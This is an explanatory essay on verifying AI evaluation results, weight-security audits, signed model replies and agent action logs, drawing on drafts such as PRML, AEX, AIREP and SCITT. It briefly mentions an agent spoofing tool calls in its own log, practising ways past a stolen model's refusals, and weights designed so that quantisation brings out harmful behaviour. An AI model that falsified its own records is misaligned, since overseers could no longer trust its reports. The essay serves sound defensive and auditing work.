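A model hub could require developers to sign models with OpenSSF Model Signing, but no format is as established for test results, evidence of how a developer protects its weights, or records of what an AI agent did. The proposals for test results and agent actions are mostly experimental, and many are the work of one or two people. Several organisations have published lists of controls for weight security, but developers, auditors and buyers haven't settled on one.

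### One model, two scores

Suppose an evaluator runs one model twice on the same interactive puzzles and gets scores of 60% and 95%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. The first harness works the same way for every company's model. The second uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context during long tasks.

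Someone comparing the model with a rival needs the first score, while a customer who will use the developer's features may care more about the second. But a signed statement that contained only the model, the test and the score could give either one and still be accurate.

Evaluation results also depend on the answer key. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) examines how the rankings of unchanged systems can shift. One of its experiments scores the systems on the same 498 documents with two versions of the answer key.

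A result that the bank could interpret would need at least these fields:

| Field | Example for the refusal test | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | 77c2…0b | The bank applies the result to a different copy |
| Test version | Version 1.3, with digests of the requests and scoring rule | Two evaluators use one name for different tests |
| Test software | Name, version and digest of the harness | Scores from two harnesses look comparable |
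| Settings | One attempt per request, no system prompt | The bank compares it with a test that allowed five attempts |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters off | The bank expects refusals that came from a filter |
| Score and interval | 970 of 1,000, or 95.7% to 97.9% | A small test looks as precise as a large one |
| Evaluator | The account that signed, and who scored the replies | Nobody knows whom to ask about a doubtful score |
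| Funding | The developer paid but couldn't block publication | The bank assumes that the evaluator was independent |
| Dates | Run on 1–3 February 2027 | An old result looks current |

The safeguards field matters because developers often run separate filters around a model in their own service, and the four files contain only the model. If 200 of the 970 refusals came from such a filter, the bank's downloaded copy might refuse only 770 requests.

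The interval (a 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method) shows how far chance could have affected the score. If the evaluator had sent 100 requests and counted 97 refusals, the score would still be 97%, but the interval would run from 91.5% to 99.0%. A bank that requires 95% could accept the larger test and would have reason to doubt the smaller one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents, builds this caution into its pass rule:

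LCB[μ(A*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ

Here μ(A*) is the average score of the agent's work, μ(b) is the baseline's score, LCB is the lower end of the confidence interval, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. The agent passes only if a cautious estimate of its improvement is large enough.

A confidence interval does not account for errors caused by a bad scoring rule. NAAIMES (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, whose grading criteria can be hard to define. For an open-ended test, the record should identify the people or program that graded the replies.

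Several formats could hold these fields. in-toto has a general predicate for software test results, and Every Eval Ever, a community project, has a schema for evaluation runs and a shared collection of results. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a format mainly for recording AI decisions, adds an experimental profile for evaluations. The profile records separately whether a test ran and what its result was, so that a test nobody ran can't appear as a pass. Abak's software can convert results from one evaluation tool, LightEval, but a person must supply facts such as whether the evaluator is independent. The signature covers what that person claims but doesn't show that it is true.

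### Fixing the pass mark before the run

Even a complete record can't show that the evaluator chose its pass mark before it saw the score. PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small format for this purpose. Its author explains it in a funding appeal, Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*:

1. The evaluator writes nine fields in a text file with a canonical encoding.
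2. It hashes the file with SHA-256.
3. It gets a trusted timestamp for the hash, and can also record the hash in Rekor.
4. It runs the test.
5. Anyone can later hash the file again and check that the criteria haven't changed.

The example in PyPI's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* commits an evaluator to a refusal rate of at least 95% on 500 samples and fixes the dataset digest, random seed and model version. If the evaluator later lowered the pass mark to 90%, the file's hash would no longer match. But the example identifies the model by name and date, and a rented model's name may not identify one configuration. The main PRML tool, described on PyPI, can avoid this by producing an in-toto test result whose subject is a model digest.

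In September 2026, a 13-page individual draft proposed a SCITT profile, or set of rules, for using SCITT's logs with PRML. If every plan were in one log, people could easily see which results were missing, which they couldn't do with private timestamps.

A timestamp or receipt proves only that the criteria existed by a certain time. It doesn't prove that the run came afterwards, as the tool's documentation acknowledges. An evaluator could test the model privately, see a score of 96%, and only then register a pass mark of 95%.

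The evaluator could make this harder by committing to a pool of 10,000 requests when it registers, then using a later lottery draw to select the 1,000 that count. Because nobody would know the selection at registration, a secret rehearsal would need ten times as many requests to cover every possibility. The rehearsal would still give the evaluator a good idea of the score, so the draw would discourage cheating but not rule it out.

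Public random numbers can also help outsiders judge a secret test. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) covers random sampling from private data that its owner has already committed to. It cites an earlier system, TRUCE, in which the owner commits to each test item separately and reveals only the items in an auditor's sample. In the refusal test, a regulator could read 20 of the 1,000 requests while the rest stayed secret. If 900 were crude, the sample would almost certainly make that obvious.

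Plan writers must also disclose what they already know. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* does this well. Its plan, frozen on 3 October 2026, labels three training runs as earlier than the freeze and ten as later additions. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* calls for a longer list than PRML does, including the tools, budgets, stopping rules and statistical analysis. Every audit also uses up part of a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if it is never finished, so an evaluator who repeats a test until the model passes uses up more of the allowance each time.

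*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes another protocol, which covers both registration and reporting. Two of its ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which may help the protocol reach regulators but doesn't make it Commission policy.

PRML is at an early stage. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* reports that each of four implementations exposed a different fault in the specification. PRML's author wrote all four himself, and in *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* on Manifund, he asks for an outsider to try to break the encoding and the registry.

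The evaluator also sets the pass mark in a PRML file, and the bank may need a different one. *Agent Qualification Statements* (Schrock, 2026) puts what an evaluator observed in one statement and lets the relying party set the thresholds in its own policy. If the evaluator's pass mark was 90% and the bank's is 95%, the bank needs the score, because a passing score could still be below 95%.

### What an auditor could state about the weights

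A digest can't show that a model was stolen, because the thief's copy has the same digest as the original. An auditor therefore has to examine how the developer stores and handles the weights.

Because the four files are already published, theft no longer matters, and the bank cares only about who could have altered them before the developer signed them. But suppose the bank also pays the developer to host model-2, a private model trained on the bank's documents. Someone who stole its weights could try to extract the bank's data from them, or practise getting past the model's refusals without anyone noticing.

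Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, lists weight theft first among the threats to model weights. Yet the fields in this draft hold hashes, model details, keys and signatures, and none records who can copy the weights. An auditor's statement could cover four claims that address theft more directly:

| Claim | How the auditor could test it | What should stay secret |
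|---|---|---|
| Every copy is on an approved system | Search storage and backups, then compare them with the developer's list | Where the copies are |
| Copying needs two approvals | Try with one, then compare past copies with approval records | Who can approve |
| Few people can change the approval rules | Read the access settings | Their names and accounts |
| The developer would notice a large outgoing transfer | Send a harmless file of the same size | What sets off the alarm |

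The statement should also give the period and the size of any sample. Suppose staff copied the weights 2,000 times in a quarter, mostly to start new servers, and the auditor checked 60 of those copies. If 5% of the copies lacked a second approval, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a thief needs only one copy, and if just one of the 2,000 lacked approval, the auditor would have a 3% chance of finding it. Software could compare all 2,000 copies with the approval records, but it would miss the theft if the thief had avoided the logging.

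The existing lists of controls serve different purposes. NIST's general catalogue includes dual authorization. In August 2025, NIST proposed *overlays* that select and adapt its controls for AI, including one for AI developers. An overlay would fit easily into an OSCAL profile.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can have its management system certified, but the certificate doesn't establish that the company's defences would stop a particular kind of thief. ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI, in April 2025. The requirements include logging system and user actions, which would help investigators after a theft.

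*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, addresses theft most directly. It defines five security levels by the attacker a developer should be able to resist, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Buyers can understand these levels easily, but auditors would find them hard to certify, because certifying one means forecasting whether the developer would resist such an attacker. An auditor can check individual measures, such as whether copying the weights needs two approvals, so it could more safely list which of the measures recommended for a level it had found in place.

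The public part of the statement could contain the list of controls, the period covered, the auditor's name and a digest of the full report. Selective disclosure could restrict the detailed findings to regulators. Publishing the security level is risky because a list of developers at level 2 would help thieves choose a target. Customers have a stronger claim than the public to know the level, but they should have to keep it confidential.

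### Signing a model's replies

When the bank rents a model, it may do so through a reseller instead of directly from the developer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and appeared in 187 research papers. Almost 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity.

AEX adds a signed field to each reply. The bank's software requests a signature and sends a nonce. The provider hashes the request with the nonce, hashes the reply, and signs the two digests together. The bank repeats both calculations, so it can detect whether a reseller changed the request or the reply. If the bank marks the signature as required, a service that can't supply one should return an error.

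Some changes are legitimate, such as a tracking number that a company's gateway might add to every request. AEX therefore lets the bank choose which fields the signature covers. The signature can also record that certain fields were absent, so a reseller can't insert a hidden instruction into one of them. If the bank trusts a gateway to rewrite requests, the gateway signs a receipt for each change.

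Many services send replies in pieces as the model writes them. AEX links the pieces in a chain:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is a hash of piece *i* and its position. Deleting, altering or reordering a piece changes the final value, and cutting the reply short leaves it without the final signature.

AEX protects the bank from resellers much better than from the provider. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights produced a reply or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. A provider that switched to a cheaper model could still sign every reply correctly. Guan has tested a prototype with simulated services on a local machine, not with a commercial provider.

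Sharif tries to identify the model as well, using a chain of five signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each reply. Each record refers to the one before, so the bank could start from a reply and follow the chain back to a digest of the training documents.

The links in what Sharif calls "an unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence" depend on the provider's honesty. The provider signs the deployment record, which connects its reply-signing key to a set of weights. If the provider then ran a smaller model and kept signing with the same key, every signature would still pass verification. The example deployment record includes a hardware report that could expose the switch, but the draft's procedure for checking the full chain has no step for verifying that report.

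The record for quantised copies is more useful. It gives the largest and average differences between the original and compressed weights in each layer, so the bank would learn how close the copy is, which it can't learn from digests. Sharif suggests that unusually large differences may be a sign of tampering. But an attacker could design the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the harmful behaviour, and the differences would then be no larger than usual.

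The draft doesn't specify how to turn its JSON records into bytes before signing, so a signature made by one correct program could fail to verify in another. Providers would remove old keys from their public list after a recommended 30 days, so a bank checking a reply from last year would have to ask the provider for the key. This version of the draft expired on 2 October 2026.

### Recording what an agent did

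An *agent* is a model that acts through other software, for instance by sending payments or changing code. Suppose the bank hires a contractor whose agent pays invoices, and the bank approves a payment of $4,000. "The agent paid the invoice" could mean that somebody approved the payment, that the instruction reached the payment program, that the program tried to pay, or that the money arrived.

AIREP uses a separate record for each stage:

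| Record | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Decision | The contractor's system approved the payment |
| Control | It sent the instruction, or the payment program received it |
| Execution | The payment program reported paying, failing or holding back |
| Effect | Somebody observed the supplier's balance afterwards |

The Control record contains a digest of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a digest of the action carried out. If the program paid $40,000, the digests should differ. Software can compare all the records and report whether each check succeeded, failed, lacked a record or could not be decided. Abak keeps these outcomes separate so that a missing record never counts as a success.

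Agentic Process Evidence, from Kainan and Hershman at JFrog, instead uses a single in-toto statement whose subject is the finished code change that agents helped to write. The statement gives the digests of the session logs and can list the models, tools and company policies involved. A gate can then refuse any code change that lacks this evidence. The format requires the name of an accountable owner, but the reviewers and models are optional, so a company that wants human review recorded would have to require the reviewers field in its own policy.

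*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format meant to preserve whole conversations, with entries for prompts, replies, tool calls, tool results, the model's written reasoning and system events. An investigator could compare the reasoning with what the agent did. The draft also maps its fields to eleven kinds of requirement in laws and standards, including the logging rules in the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

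It recommends keeping the records for at least 12 months. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the records may contain personal data and confidential reasoning. A company therefore has to weigh an investigator's needs against its duty to keep no more personal data than necessary.

| Design | What one record covers | Form | Testing or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | One request and reply | Signed field in a JSON reply | Prototype with local tests |
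| AIREP | One stage of one action | Signed JSON | The project's own tests and two outside implementations |
| Agentic Process Evidence | All the sessions behind one outcome | in-toto statement in DSSE | Kainan and Hershman report no results from operation |
| Conversation records | One conversation | COSE_Sign1 | Draft specification; the February version expired in August 2026 |

AIREP has the most test evidence of the three designs for agents, but that evidence is still limited. All 54 commands in its release check succeeded, which shows that the project's own programs behave as its author intended. One outsider wrote software that produces records, and another wrote software that checks them. The checking software's results matched the expected answers in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the remaining case to a mistake in the expected answers. But the two outsiders worked on different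 versions, so outside software for producing and checking records has not yet been tested together on the same version.

### What an operator's own log can prove

The contractor runs the agent and also writes its log. If the log is signed, the bank knows that the contractor, or somebody with its key, wrote it. If an independent witness signed the latest entry on Friday, the contractor can't change or drop earlier entries on Monday without making the check fail. The lowest of AIREP's three assurance classes requires only that the records are consistent with one another, which an attacker could achieve by inventing all of them. The second also requires an accepted signature, and the third also requires a witness.

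As Abak acknowledges, none of this shows that the contractor recorded the truth on Friday, or recorded everything.

The agent can also produce false entries. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An operator should therefore collect the log with software that the agent can't reach, such as a proxy that all its tool calls pass through.

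Hardware can help show that the intended logging program was running, and Birkholz and colleagues want to use remote attestation for this. But the bank would have to check the hardware report separately from the log. Slides from the SCITT group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) include a case in which a record's signature and log receipt are valid but the hardware report has an old nonce. The bank could then trust that the record was in the log, but not that a trustworthy machine had produced it.

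An operator's log is still useful because it commits the operator to one version of events. If the contractor logged a payment of $4,000 and the payment company's records show $40,000, the contractor can't change its entry unnoticed. The bank gets better evidence if the payment company also signs. At the same meeting, employees of Microsoft and Arm proposed letting SCITT logs accept one statement with several signatures, after checking each signature. The contractor and the payment company could then sign the same payment record, and a false record would require both of them to lie or lose control of their keys.

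### Thirty-nine drafts

The SCITT group's page at the IETF listed 39 related drafts on 23 November 2026. Nineteen have titles that mention AI or agents, and 15 of those mention agents. The true number of AI drafts is a little higher because some titles, such as PRML's, mention neither.

One of the 15 drafts is a notice that its author has abandoned the idea. Of the 14 live drafts, five concern a single design, the Agent Action Capsule, and two concern another, CIRIS. Judging by the titles, the 14 contain about nine separate designs for agents.

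The IETF has not endorsed any of these drafts. An internet draft is a working document that lasts at most six months unless somebody renews it. A working group that adopts a draft takes control of the text and may still change or abandon it. The SCITT group has not adopted any of the 19 AI drafts.

Some of this variety is useful. Nobody has much experience with disputes over what an agent did, so trying several designs is a reasonable way to find out whether investigators will need the full conversation, four separate records or a summary tied to the outcome.

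The differences in how projects encode and hash records are harder to defend. Steven Mih, who wrote the main Agent Action Capsule draft, reported in July on a test in which seven parties tried to make their records work together. Each had devised its own rules for turning a record into bytes and computing an identifier from them. One project discovered "the hard way" that it had to hash the 32 bytes of an identifier, not the 64 characters people use to write it. Both inputs represent the same number, but they give different hashes. Nobody learns anything about agents from such differences, and each pair of projects has to find the mismatch on its own.

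Mih proposed that the SCITT group adopt one set of rules for this layer and let others define what the records mean. The rules started in his own draft, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the test supports his diagnosis. Four independently written programs also produced identical bytes, so agreement is technically possible. By late November the group had adopted a receipt format presented at the same meeting, but the group's page listed no adopted document for Mih's proposal.

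Another group may end up defining what agent records contain. One possibility is an auditing group, which Brooks (2026) took part in discussing in May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Mih's slides in July still described such a group as a future step. A separate IETF meeting in July considered forming a group for the protocols agents use to communicate. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants in a non-binding show of hands favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. In the same poll, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, and 42 said they were willing to implement the protocols.
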